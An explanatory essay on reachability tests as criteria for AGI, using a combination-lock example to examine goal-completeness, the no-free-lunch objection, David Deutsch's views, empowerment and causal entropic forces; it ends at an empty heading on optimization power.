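# Reachability tests as criteria for artificial general intelligence

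## States, goals and what it means to reach them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a human's. There is no agreed test for when a system qualifies. Some proposals define it by what a system can bring about. They describe a world as a set of possible states, pick out some of those states as goals, and count a system as generally intelligent if it reaches the goals, or enough of them. A test of this form is a reachability test. The term is not established and no single benchmark has that name, but the same form appears in "goal-completeness", a 2023 proposal that a system should be able to steer toward any goal it is given, in theorems about agents, in forecasting questions, and in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games with unstated goals.

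### Why people want a criterion

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. People have since used it for several kinds of highly capable system, which makes claims about progress hard to check.

Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on how the goal is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Automation requires deployment as well as capability, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 69-year gap. Forecasting platforms cannot resolve a question about "reaching AGI" directly, so they write criteria that somebody can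 verify, and those criteria cover less than the idea they stand for. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes the platforms' dates earlier, because narrower criteria are easier to meet.

Two well-known definitions of AGI don't refer to states. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, sorts systems by performance and generality. Performance runs from "Emerging", about the level of an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "Superhuman", which means better than everyone. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper classes the protein-structure program AlphaFold as superhuman and narrow, and ChatGPT, as it stood in September 2023, as general and "Emerging". The scheme includes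 no test, and the paper leaves open which tasks a general system must handle and what share of them it has to master.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for this by adapting the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Ten abilities, among them reading and writing, working memory and visual processing, each contribute 10 percent to a total score. Of the two models tested, GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that equal weighting is one choice among many, and that a system with no long-term memory would be badly impaired even if it scored 90 percent.

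Both definitions measure systems against people, and both need somebody to list tasks or abilities. A reachability test might need neither, because the goals can come from the environment's own states, and one can check whether a system has brought a state about without testing a sample of people. The drawback is a much narrower idea of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues list planning a sequence of actions toward a goal as one of five skills under on-the-spot reasoning, which is itself one of their ten abilities. A reachability proposal defines intelligence by that kind of skill alone, on the assumption that a system which attains enough different goals must have most of the other abilities as well.

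### Environments, states and actions

The vocabulary comes from planning, the branch of robotics and AI concerned with computing courses of action. LaValle's chapter on *discrete planning*, part of a standard textbook, builds a problem from five pieces:

- a set $X$ of states, finite or countably infinite;
- for each state $x$, a finite set $U(x)$ of available actions;
- a transition function $f$, where $f(x,u)$ is the state that results from action $u$ in state $x$;
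- an initial state $x_I$;
- a set $X_G$ of goal states.

A solution is a finite sequence of actions that leads from $x_I$ to some state in $X_G$. The states, the actions and the transition function together make up the environment, and $X$ is its state space.

An invented example is a combination lock with four buttons, A to D, and a code of six presses, such as B, D, A, A, C, B. A correct press advances the lock one step, and a wrong press returns it to the start. The lock has seven states, numbered 0 to 6 by the steps completed, and is open in state 6. Any press in state 6 locks it again and returns it to 0. A display shows the current state. There are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ possible codes.

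A goal is a set of states. "Open the lock" is the set {6}, and "get at least halfway" is {3, 4, 5, 6}. Seven states form 127 non-empty sets, so there are 127 such goals. Sequences of sets give more, such as "reach 3, go back to 0, then open". But these goals cannot depend on anything the states leave out. "Open the lock without pressing C more than twice" is not a set of these seven states, because none of them records how often anyone has pressed C. Expressing it would require adding that count to the description, which would enlarge the state space. Every reachability test depends in this way on how someone chose to describe the states.

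*Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (Garcia, 2024) puts the same ideas in plainer terms. An environment is a collection of physical or digital objects, including the agent, and a state is one specific combination of their properties. Switching the agent off therefore changes the state, even if nothing else differs. A single property without an upper bound makes the state space infinite, so the states can't all be counted the way the lock's can.

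An agent can select its actions with a plan, which is a fixed sequence, or with a policy, which is a rule that chooses an action for whatever state comes up. LaValle notes in *Planning Algorithms* that control theory developed feedback policies so that a system could adapt its response during execution. For example, the plan B, D, A, A, C, B opens the lock from state 0, but from state 2 it leaves the lock in state 1, because the first B is wrong there and the rest of the sequence is then out of step. A policy that reads the display opens the lock from any state. A goal-conditioned agent also takes the goal as an input and chooses its actions to suit it.

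### Reachable and attained

A state is reachable if at least one sequence of available actions leads to it. In a small environment, we can find the reachable set mechanically by starting with the initial state, adding every state that one action leads to, and repeating until nothing new turns up. For the lock, this gives {0}, then {0, 1}, then {0, 1, 2}, and after six rounds all seven states. Since the lock can also fall back to 0 from any state, every state is reachable from every other.

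The reachable set can be smaller than the state space. Suppose the description also records whether the casing is red or blue. There are now fourteen states, but only seven are reachable, because no press changes the casing's color. An agent's failure to turn a red lock blue is therefore not evidence about its intelligence.

Some authors define "reachable" more narrowly. For Garcia, a state is reachable only if the agent can conceive of it and get there in a single action. In that sense, only 0 and 4 are reachable from state 3. The choice of definition affects how one describes power. Garcia writes that an agent that acquires resources can move toward regions of the state space that were previously unreachable. Under the wider definition, the agent could already reach those regions through a longer sequence of actions that begins with acquiring the resources.

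Reachability in the wider sense depends only on the environment and the available actions, not on what the agent knows. An agent attains a reachable state when it brings that state about, either by finding a sequence of actions that leads there and carrying it out or by stumbling on one. Many reachable states are never attained, but the everyday word "can" covers both reaching and attaining. Someone who doesn't know the combination to a safe can open it in the sense that some series of turns would work, but not in the sense that they know which one.

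Three agents facing the lock show how much the two notions differ. All three have the same seven reachable states. The first agent knows the code. The second does not, but it learns by trying buttons, watching the display and remembering which presses were right, and it never repeats a mistake. The third presses buttons at random, which is a form of blind search, meaning search that does not use its results.

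| Agent | Average presses until the lock opens | Chance of opening it within 6 presses | Chance within 100 presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the code | 6 | certain | certain |
| Learns from the display | 37.5 | 1 in 4,096 | certain |
| Presses at random | 5,460 | 1 in 4,096 | about 1.7% |

The random agent needs six correct presses in a row, each with probability 1/4, which takes $(4^6 - 1)/(1 - 1/4) = 5{,}460$ presses on average. The learner makes between zero and three mistakes at each position, 1.5 on average. A mistake at position $k$ adds $k$ presses, one for the mistake and $k-1$ to get back to the same place. The six position numbers sum to 21, so the learner needs $6 + 1.5 \times 21 = 37.5$ presses on average and $6 + 3 \times 21 = 69$ in the worst case.

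The table shows that a test's result depends on the budget and on what the agent can observe. The budget is the limit on actions, time, computing or retries within which the agent must attain the goal. With six presses, the learner does no better than the random agent. With a hundred, the learner always succeeds and the random agent almost never does. With no limit, even the random agent opens the lock with probability one. A claim that an agent attains the goal is therefore incomplete unless it includes the budget. Covering the display doesn't change the reachable set, but it makes the learner's method stop working, because the learner can't tell whether a press was right until the lock opens.

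*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) gives the formula for a standard robot navigation score that combines reachability and attainment. A run in which the agent misses the goal scores 0. A successful run scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path the agent took, so a route twice as long as necessary scores 0.5. The final score is the average over all runs. The shortest path concerns reachability, while success and the path taken concern attainment. If presses count as distance, the agent that knows the code scores 1 on the lock, a learner that took 40 presses scores 0.15, and a random agent that took 5,460 scores about 0.001. The tester has to know the shortest path in advance, which is practical for a lock or a floor plan but impractical for most of what people do.

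What counts as the agent also matters. Lassiter and Bent find no standard definition of the word, but the loosest one is enough for a reachability test: the agent is whatever chooses the actions. For a modern language model, that usually includes a harness, the software around the model that passes it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Burnell and colleagues argue for evaluating the whole system, and accept the awkward result that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness. On the lock, a model that remembers nothing from one press to the next, and so presses at random, needs 5,460 presses on average. A harness can reduce the average to 37.5, with no change to the model, if it reads the display, records the result of every press, repeats the right press at each position once it is known, and until then rules out the presses that have failed there.

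### General over what?

A narrow system performs well only in the domain it was built or trained for. A general system can be free of this restriction in two quite different ways.

Generality over goals means that the agent reaches many different goals within one environment. On the lock, this requires only a table with 49 entries, one for each pair of current state and target state, which is enough to bring the lock from any state to any other by the shortest route. Such a table is a goal-conditioned agent, but it becomes nearly useless if the lock's code changes.

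Generality over environments means that the agent can handle environments it has not encountered before. The learner from the table above has some of this generality, since it opens a lock with any of the 4,096 codes. Early writing on AGI covered generality over both environments and goals. Burnell and colleagues quote a definition from Goertzel's book that requires solving complex problems "in a variety of contexts" and learning to solve problems unknown when the system was made. Navigation researchers test generality over environments by placing the agent in a building it has never seen. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system performs well enough. Each task fixes both an environment and a goal, so this definition does not separate the two kinds of generality.

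The distinction depends on where one draws the boundary of an environment. One could treat all 4,096 locks as a single environment with $4{,}096 \times 7 = 28{,}672$ states, in which the code is part of the state and no press changes it. Opening whichever lock one is given is then a single goal in a single environment, and the 49-entry table fails at it. If the environment is the whole world, an agent that attains every reachable goal in it has nothing left to generalize to. "Any goal in one environment" can thus be a trivial demand or an enormous one, depending entirely on the environment.

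Scores on a single lock can also be misleading. The table needs six presses to open the lock it was made for, while the learner needs 37.5 on average, so a test on that lock alone ranks the less general system first. The learner is also narrow, since it is a program of a few lines that can only open locks of this design. Changing the lock's code would be enough to reveal the table's limits, but only environments other than locks would reveal the learner's.

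Three questions sort the proposals:

- What does the test measure? It may concern which states are reachable, or which goals an agent attains, and in the second case the budget and the agent's prior knowledge are part of the answer.
- Does the score depend on a metric chosen for one domain? Presses mean something on a lock and rooms visited mean something in one video game, but neither says how an agent would do elsewhere.
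- Could a narrow system pass?

If opening this one lock were the criterion for AGI, the test would measure whether a system reaches a single goal, and the score would be the number of presses. A table small enough to fit on an index card would pass.

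## Goal-completeness: steering toward any goal one is given

Opening one lock is a poor criterion because it tests only one goal. In *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Liron Shapira called an AI goal-complete if it takes an arbitrary goal as input and outputs actions that "effectively steer the future toward that goal". He thinks this is what most people mean by AGI, and that humans have this property to a degree that no other animal or program does.

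A goal-complete AI is thus a goal-conditioned agent whose environment is the whole world. The definition doesn't require a list of tasks or a sample of people to compare the AI with, but "arbitrary" and "effectively" still have to be defined. A commenter on the post criticized both words.

### From universal computation to universal steering

A Turing machine is an idealized computer with an unlimited tape of symbols and a fixed table of rules for reading and rewriting them. Each table carries out one computation, such as adding or sorting. Some machines are universal, meaning that they can produce the same output as any other Turing machine if that machine's description and input are written on the tape. A system that can do this, given enough time and memory, is Turing-complete.

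Shapira applies the same idea to goals. A narrow AI has one goal built in, just as an ordinary Turing machine has one computation built in. A chess engine, for example, steers only toward checkmate. A goal-complete AI reads its goal from its input, as a universal machine reads its computation from its tape, so it can pursue the chess engine's goal or that of any other AI. In the lock example from the previous section, the program that can only open the lock corresponds to the narrow AI, and the 49-entry table, which can take the lock from any state to any other, corresponds to the goal-complete AI.

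He also draws a prediction from the history of electronics. Engineers once designed a separate circuit for each video game, including Breakout in 1976. General-purpose chips later replaced those circuits, even for games like Breakout whose rules don't require a universal computer. A microwave oven now contains a chip that could run any program, plus one program to run the oven. Shapira expects a general AI system that accepts many goals to replace narrow systems in the same way, and to beat them at their own tasks. He saw GPT-4 as the furthest step so far toward such a system, because it accepted a very wide range of requests in ordinary language. He also expects goal-complete AI to be dangerous, and thinks humans lose control in most futures that contain it.

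A computer engineer in the comments disputed the prediction. He argued that chips displaced custom circuits because chips were cheap and extremely reliable, which AI systems are not. He described a water heater whose designer added a thermal fuse in case the controller failed with the heating element on. He expected engineers to distrust AI in the same way and put simpler systems in control. Shapira replied that a goal-complete AI should be at least as reliable as a narrow one. I doubt argument could settle this, but it doesn't matter much here, because the dispute is about what companies will build, and a criterion can be sound even if nobody builds anything that meets it.

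A more serious problem for the analogy is that a program specifies every step, while a goal specifies only where to end up. For the lock, the program is "press B, D, A, A, C, B" and the goal is {6}. An agent given the program only has to press the buttons, but an agent given the goal must already know the code or be able to find it.

The universal constructor, a concept from physics, stays closer to Turing's. *Constructor Theory* (2012), by the physicist David Deutsch, defines a constructor as anything that can cause a physical transformation and keep its ability to cause it again, as a catalyst does. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) describes a universal constructor as one that, given only a program, could cause any transformation that any other device could cause in the same circumstances. Nobody knows whether one can exist. *Origins of Life* (2017) calls this an open problem, and *Tests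 of constructor theory* says a proof should exist but does not give one. A universal constructor would still need somebody to write its programs, whereas a goal-complete AI would have to write its own, which involves most of what people call intelligence.

### Random action and the word "effectively"

Turing-completeness is also easy to achieve, often by accident, and a criterion for AGI should be harder to meet. Shapira cites the writer Gwern's collection of surprising examples, which includes CSS, the language that sets fonts and layout on web pages.

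The commenter Razied showed how easily a system could meet the goal-completeness criterion. He described an AI that takes random actions until it happens to hit a goal state, so it eventually reaches any goal. If "effectively" puts no limit on the number of actions, this AI is goal-complete. All three agents at the lock also steer effectively under that reading, because each of them eventually opens it.

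Shapira conceded that an AI that tries every action one at a time is a degenerate case of goal-completeness, but added that Turing-completeness has degenerate cases too, such as a machine that lists every possible output. The comparison gives his argument little support. A machine that lists every output is not universal, because it never picks out the right one, whereas the random agent can read the display and stop when the lock opens. Also, a universal machine that takes a century over each step is still universal because Turing-completeness has no speed requirement, while goal-completeness has almost no content without one.

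One way to repair the definition is to ask how the cost grows as the problem gets bigger. Longer codes separate the three agents much more sharply:

| Length of code | Knows the code | Learns from the display, at most | Presses at random, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 69 | 5,460 |
| 12 | 12 | 246 | 22.4 million |
| 20 | 20 | 650 | 1.47 trillion |

At one press per second, the random agent would need about 46,000 years on average to enter the twenty-press code. The learner's worst case grows roughly with the square of the code's length, while the random agent's average quadruples with every added press. Computer scientists use this kind of difference to separate practical methods from impractical ones, and a definition of "effectively" could use it too. But this would only work for goals whose size can be measured. A lock can be measured by the length of its code, but it isn't clear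 how to measure "end malaria" or "write a good novel".

Razied's premise also requires that no mistake be permanent, which is true of the lock. Suppose instead that the lock jams for good at the tenth wrong press. The random agent then gets ten runs at the code, each with a 1 in 4,096 chance, so it opens the lock in about one trial in 410, no matter how long it continues. The learner makes nine mistakes on average and succeeds 57 percent of the time. The agent that knows the code always succeeds. Much of the real world is like the lock that jams, because people can't undo a death or a forest fire. In such an environment, random action doesn't reach every goal even with unlimited time, and the agents differ in how often they succeed as well as in how long they take.

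Shapira's own account of "effectively" is looser than either repair. He writes that people, given any goal, can very often steer the future "closer toward it". In another comment, he says that many people in the smartest quartile can produce plans that should do much better than random on a very broad range of goals. If that is the standard, it is an odd one for human-like generality, since it doesn't cover the other three quarters of humanity. "Closer" also requires a measure of distance. The lock's display provides one, but the definition doesn't specify how to measure progress on goals in general, and choosing a separate measure for each kind of goal would bring back domain-specific metrics. For a general measure, Shapira points to Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of "optimization power".

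### The no-free-lunch objection

Razied also objected to the word "arbitrary". He argued that a goal amounts to a function to optimize, and that all optimizers perform equally well on average across all functions, so his random-action program would be as good as a superintelligence.

The argument rests on the no-free-lunch theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready. Let $V$ be a finite set of options and $S$ a finite set of scores, and let a function $f: V \to S$ give each option a score. Suppose $f$ is drawn at random from the $|S|^{|V|}$ such functions, each equally likely, and a searcher can learn about $f$ only by trying options. Then, not counting repeated tries, no method of searching $V$ for high scores does better on average than blind search.

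This is because drawing $f$ in this way is the same as rolling a separate die for each option. The scores seen so far carry no information about the rest, so it makes no difference which option the searcher tries next.

The lock behaves like this when somebody covers the display. Suppose the lock resets before each attempt, and an agent enters a whole code and learns only whether the lock opened. After any number of failures, all the untried codes remain equally likely. Trying the codes in any order therefore takes 2,048.5 attempts on average, and a brilliant agent does no better than one that tries them alphabetically.

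With the display visible, each attempt earns a score from 0 to 6, the number of correct presses before the first mistake. There are $7^{4096}$, or about $10^{3461}$, ways to assign such scores to 4,096 codes, and only 4,096 of these assignments describe a lock of this design. In all of them, if one code scores 4, every code that begins with the same four presses scores at least 4. The learner relies on this regularity, and would have none to rely on if all $10^{3461}$ assignments were possible.

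Other commenters similarly replied that the functions we meet in our world are not random draws. Razied correctly answered that physics restricts the possible states, which are the options in $V$, but not goals, which are functions on those states. For example, {1, 4} is as much a goal as {6}, however regular the lock is.

I think the objection still fails, because the theorem assumes that the searcher doesn't know $f$, but a goal-complete AI receives the goal as its input. Nobody in the thread gives this reason.

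The lock is small enough to check this over all 127 of its goals. The agents are told a goal drawn at random, the lock starts at 0, and an agent succeeds if the lock is in one of the goal's states after exactly six presses. The agent that knows the code can finish in any of the seven states, making deliberate mistakes first if it has presses to spare, so it attains all 127 goals. The random agent succeeds about half the time, because each state belongs to 64 of the 127 goals. On average across all goals, the agent that knows the code needs 0.94 presses to first reach a goal state, the learner 3.5 and the random agent 84. These averages are low because 64 of the goals include state 0 and need no presses. Competence therefore helps a great deal even when every possible goal counts equally, as Razied wanted.

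The theorem doesn't explain Razied's own example. He pointed out that most goals, taken literally, would specify a location for every atom in the universe, and that a human does no better on these than random action. That may well be true, but the reason is that nobody can put every atom where they want it, so everyone scores close to zero.

The theorem does matter when a system has to discover how its environment works. If every possible rule for what buttons do counts equally, trying one button gives no information about the others, and learning is useless. No agent can learn well across all conceivable environments weighted equally, so any measure that averages over environments has to weight some more than others.

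Some goals, such as finding a password, are easy to check but give no hint of where to look. People often set such goals. If the password were truly random, a superintelligence restricted to typing guesses would do no better than anyone else. Without that restriction, it would probably look for another route, such as asking the owner. Most goals people set do give hints. A house with one wall missing is visibly closer to finished than a pile of bricks, and a builder can use that information.

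People can state only a tiny fraction of all possible goals. A world with only 1,000 states has $2^{1000}$ possible goals, or about $10^{301}$. There are about $10^{143}$ English messages of up to 100 characters, counting only letters and spaces, and most are gibberish. Even if each one named a different goal, they would cover less than one goal in $10^{157}$. So "arbitrary goal" has to mean something like "any goal that somebody can express". Shapira seems to accept this when he praises GPT-4 for the range of its natural-language prompts. But then a tester has to choose which expressible goals to include and how much each one counts, which means drawing up the list of tasks that the definition seemed to avoid.

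Shapira's fallback is that agents form two clusters: humans, natural selection and probably future AI in one, and other animals and narrow AI in the other. Natural selection fits oddly in the first cluster, since nobody can give it a goal. The clusters may be real, but they don't set a threshold for passing. As it stands, goal-completeness measures whether an agent attains a goal without specifying a budget, and it has no metric for performance, domain-specific or otherwise. Whether a narrow system passes therefore depends on details that the definition leaves open. The 49-entry table passes if the lock is the whole environment, and the random agent passes in any environment where mistakes are reversible and time is unlimited.

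### People as universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch makes a claim about people that resembles goal-completeness in machines. He argues that every physical transformation is either impossible because the laws of nature forbid it or "achievable, given the right knowledge". The newsletter *Travelling at the speed of light* quotes the passage at greater length, with examples: nature forbids faster-than-light communication, stars form from hydrogen without help, and raw materials can become a radio telescope only where somebody has the knowledge to build one.

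He argues that there is no third category, of transformations that physics permits but no knowledge could bring about. If a permitted transformation stayed out of reach whatever anyone knew, that would be a regularity in nature, and regularities have explanations. The explanation would be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so physics would forbid the transformation after all.

Deutsch includes time and resources in the description of a transformation, which makes his claim more precise than Shapira's. For example, opening the lock from state 0 is impossible in five presses but achievable in six with the right knowledge, which is the code. This only shows which outcomes are reachable. To conclude that people could reach them, one must also show that people can acquire the knowledge. Deutsch relies here on his view that people are universal explainers, able to create any explanation.

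Deutsch (2019) supports this view with the universality of computation. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can emulate any other, so human brains can think whatever an AGI can. The only limits are speed and memory, and technology can extend both. I find this step less convincing than the first because it leaves the same gap between a program and a goal. Being able to run any program doesn't show that a person would ever come up with the one they need.

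On the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, the interviewer challenged Deutsch's claim with a survey in which 21 to 24 percent of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy. He asked whether people at that level, who can't total a bank deposit slip, could create the theory of quantum computing. The survey measures what people can do with the knowledge they have now, so it doesn't refute Deutsch. It does show that his claim predicts little about what a particular person will achieve with a given amount of time and resources. Many people whom he counts as universal would fail a test with a time limit.

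### Why Deutsch doubts a behavioral test

Deutsch is skeptical of testing whether a machine can attain goals, partly because of what he thinks an AGI is for. In a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he says the defining ability of people, human or artificial, is creating new explanations. The full essay contrasts a temperature converter with a program that explains dark matter. Programmers can specify the converter by listing the right outputs, but they can't specify the explainer this way, because anyone who could list the acceptable explanations would already have them, and none would be new.

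A commenter in the LessWrong thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* objected that programmers don't need a list of successful outputs. They could generate hypotheses at random and check each against the data, which would be inefficient but would work. Another replied that Deutsch surely meant identifying reasonable hypotheses in a short time. As with the random-action objection, blind search can pass a test that sets no budget. The first commenter is right that a test can recognize success without listing every successful output, as the lock's display does. But agreement with the data is a weak check on an explanation. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch also requires good explanations to be hard to vary while still accounting for what they are meant to explain, and it is much less clear how to automate that.

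Deutsch also argues that a program's output doesn't show where the knowledge in it came from. A program that makes a good joke may be thinking, or it may be repeating a joke that its designer put there, and the words would be the same either way. He concludes in the book that judging whether something is a genuine AI always depends on an explanation of how it works.

The lock illustrates Deutsch's objection. Suppose two agents each open it in six presses, one using a code its maker stored in its memory and the other using a code it worked out yesterday from the display. Their behavior on this lock today doesn't distinguish them, but changing the code would, just as it distinguishes the 49-entry table from the learner. This behavioral test reveals something about where the agents' knowledge came from. But the second agent's programmer supplied its method for finding codes, so Deutsch could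 raise the same objection about that method. Each new kind of environment rules out one more thing the designer might have supplied, but no finite number of environments can eliminate every possibility.

Deutsch and Shapira disagree about what an AGI is as well as how to test for one. Shapira wants a system that accepts any goal, but Deutsch thinks a system that must pursue whatever goal it receives isn't an AGI. In his view, an AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide not to, drop a winning line for a more interesting one, or invent another game. He therefore says that an AGI has "no fixed, testable criterion" of success, and that a fixed goal would remove the creativity that makes it general.

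A person who is asked to open the lock and walks away ranks below the random agent on a reachability test, because they never reach the goal. Counting only subjects who try would fix this, but then somebody has to judge who is trying, and the test no longer depends on states alone. I don't think this makes such tests worthless, since most systems tested today are trained to cooperate. But it does make failure weak evidence against generality in an agent that chooses its own goals.

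Deutsch's standard resembles a reachability criterion, with ideas in place of physical states. He writes that the whole space of ideas must be open to an AGI, and that nobody should be able to prove in advance what it will never think. No test could confirm this, because a test can only sample the ideas a system has had so far.

Deutsch does allow that some achievements would persuade him. *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* (The Decoder) reports his response to a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman imagined a future GPT-8 that solves quantum gravity and explains why it picked that problem and how it reached the solution. Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. The designers could not have stored a solution they didn't have, and the system's explanation of why it chose the problem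 would be evidence about whether the goal was its own.

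## Empowerment and optimization power: two ways to put a number on reach

Goal-completeness has no scale, but two older measures do. Empowerment counts the outcomes an agent could bring about, and optimization power scores the one it achieved. Both are measured in bits, so they at least avoid units like presses or rooms that make sense in only one domain.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. Their 2008 paper, *Keep Your Options Open*, defines it as the most information an agent could send from its actuators to its sensors by acting on the environment and observing it afterwards. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel, which here is the environment. The agent is in effect leaving a message for its later self, and it can send more information if its actions can produce more distinguishable results.

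Let $A$ be a sequence of $n$ actions, fixed in advance, and $S$ the observation after the last of them. Then

$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} \big[ H(S) - H(S \mid A) \big].$$

$H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the observation, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the agent's actions are known. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over the agent's actions. In a deterministic environment, the actions determine the observation, so $H(S \mid A)$ is zero. $H(S)$ is largest when all the reachable observations are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can reach in $n$ steps, as Salge, Glackin and Polani showed in *Empowerment* (2013).

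From state 0 of the lock, six presses can end in any of the seven states, so six-step empowerment is $\log_2 7$, about 2.8 bits. Noise reduces empowerment. If the correct button sticks half the time, one press from state 0 can still lead to two states, but one-step empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.32 because the lock can now stay in state 0 after either a correct or a wrong press.

The original example was a maze of 10 by 10 squares. In five steps an agent could reach 11 squares from the most cramped position and 46 from the most open one, which correspond to an empowerment of 3.46 and 5.52 bits. Salge and colleagues report that squares with high empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. Five-step empowerment was therefore a partial guide to a square's place in the whole maze, although this fails if the maze is laid out differently beyond the fifth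 step.

Empowerment can also guide behavior. Klyubin and colleagues simulated a cart with a pole hinged to its top. At each step, a program pushed the cart left or right, whichever led to higher empowerment over the following ten pushes. The observation was the pole's angle, sorted into 101 bins. Once the pole leans too far, it ends up flat whatever the program does, so empowerment is zero. The program kept the pole upright without being given that goal.

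Empowerment would be less useful on the lock. Any press on the open lock returns it to state 0, so the open lock has a one-step empowerment of zero. Every other state has 1 bit, because the agent can either advance or start over. Looking further ahead doesn't help much, because state 0 leads to one more state than the open lock does for every horizon up to six presses, and they tie from seven presses on. An agent that knew the code and chose its actions only by empowerment would have no reason to open the lock, unless its description of the world included something behind the door. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent that maximizes empowerment won't seek out a goal state that leaves it few options.

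### The body without the agent

The agent that knows the code, the one that learns it from the display and the one that presses at random all score 2.8 bits, because the formula doesn't depend on what an agent actually does. Klyubin and colleagues compare the calculation to removing an agent's controller and studying the "empty shell", its body. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which applies the measure to a person working alongside a robot, likewise treats the maximization as a way to score a state, not to predict what the person will do.

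One variant of empowerment does take knowledge into account. An agent that doesn't know the state of the world has to average over all the possible states, which, according to Salge and colleagues, can lower its empowerment but never raise it. Suppose the code is part of the lock's state and all 4,096 codes are equally likely. For an agent that doesn't know the code, each button advances the lock with probability 1/4, so the choice of button makes no predictable difference and one-step empowerment is zero. For an agent that knows the code, it is 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues tried a similar calculation on a robot dog that tilted its head while an infrared sensor measured the distance to whatever was in front. Knowing whether a book stood there raised the dog's empowerment, because the book changed how a tilt affected the reading. But even this variant measures what an agent could do with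 its knowledge, so an agent that knew the code and pressed buttons at random would still have 1 bit of empowerment.

The choice of sensors matters as much as the choice of actions. In another early example, an agent moves around a grid with a box in the middle. If it can push the box but not perceive it, its empowerment is the same everywhere. If it can also perceive the box, its empowerment rises near the box, even though it can't do anything new, because pushing the box to different places now produces different observations. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit with a matrix that selects the parts of the state an agent seeks to control.

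Replacing the lock's display with a light that only shows whether the lock is open reduces six-step empowerment from 2.8 bits to 1, and covering the light reduces it to zero. A sensor that records every press would distinguish all 4,096 six-press sequences, which gives 12 bits from every starting state, so empowerment would no longer favor any state over another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods," since no situation offers more than any other to an agent that can perceive and do everything. They conclude that empowerment is a useful guide only if the agent's senses and powers are limited, but do not specify how limited they should be.

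### Causal entropic forces

A similar idea appeared in physics a few years later. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, suggested that adaptive behavior might arise when a system moves so as to keep its possible futures diverse. They considered every path $x$ that a system could take from its present state $x_0$ over a time $\tau$, and defined the entropy of those paths as

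$$S_c(x_0,\tau) = -k_B \int \Pr(x \mid x_0)\, \ln \Pr(x \mid x_0)\, \mathcal{D}x,$$

where $k_B$ is a physical constant that sets the units. A force $F = T_c \nabla S_c$ then pushes the system in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest, and $T_c$ sets the force's strength. Empowerment depends on the agent's best possible choice of actions, whereas this entropy depends on where random noise would take the system.

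In simulations, the force moved a particle to the middle of a box and made a cart swing up a hanging pole and balance it. Two other simulations imitated tests of animal intelligence. In one, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, freeing a third disc stuck inside. In the other, two discs in separate compartments pulled an object within reach by pushing down together on the two ends of a string. Wissner-Gross and Freer presented these as the first solutions of such tests by a simple physical process. In Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*, Simon DeDeo of the Santa Fe Institute called the paper "provocative" and "not science as usual".

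Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the formula can't produce these results. The entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. If the noise is equally strong in every state, every step contributes the same amount, so the total doesn't depend on the starting point. The total then doesn't rise in any direction, and the force is zero. According to Kappen, all the published examples have noise of this kind.

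The lock shows the same thing on a small scale. Under random pressing, each press in states 0 to 5 advances the lock with probability 1/4 and resets it with probability 3/4, which adds 0.81 bits of entropy. Six presses from state 0 therefore have a path entropy of 4.87 bits. Six presses from state 6 have 4.06 bits, because the first press there has only one possible result. Without this exception, every state would have the same path entropy, and there would be no gradient to push the lock toward any state.

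Kappen considered some ways around the problem. Walls that absorb particles would make the entropy depend on position, but the published simulations used walls that particles bounce off. Hidden variables might account for the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not for the particle or the pole. In continuous time, the path entropy is infinite and has to be measured relative to some reference motion, which Wissner-Gross and Freer didn't specify. Canessa (2013) also objected, calling the claim about diverse future paths "only partially true" in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*. Kappen's argument is a serious problem for a proposed law of intelligent behavior because it shows that the stated formula doesn't explain the simulated discs' motion, even if Wissner-Gross and Freer reported that motion accurately.

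A corrected formula still wouldn't give a test for intelligence. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) cites earlier work in which simulated agents that maximized their causal path entropy arranged themselves into spatial patterns. The paper's own, more rudimentary agents formed a polymer-like structure, because their arrangement and the limit on each agent's connections produced an attractive entropic force. Forming a pattern isn't evidence of general intelligence. The causal entropic force also depends on the probabilities of future paths, which the simulations could compute from a complete model of the discs, tube and string. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that a real agent could sample futures from a model it had learned, but learning that model is the hard part for an agent in an unfamiliar place.

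### Optimization power

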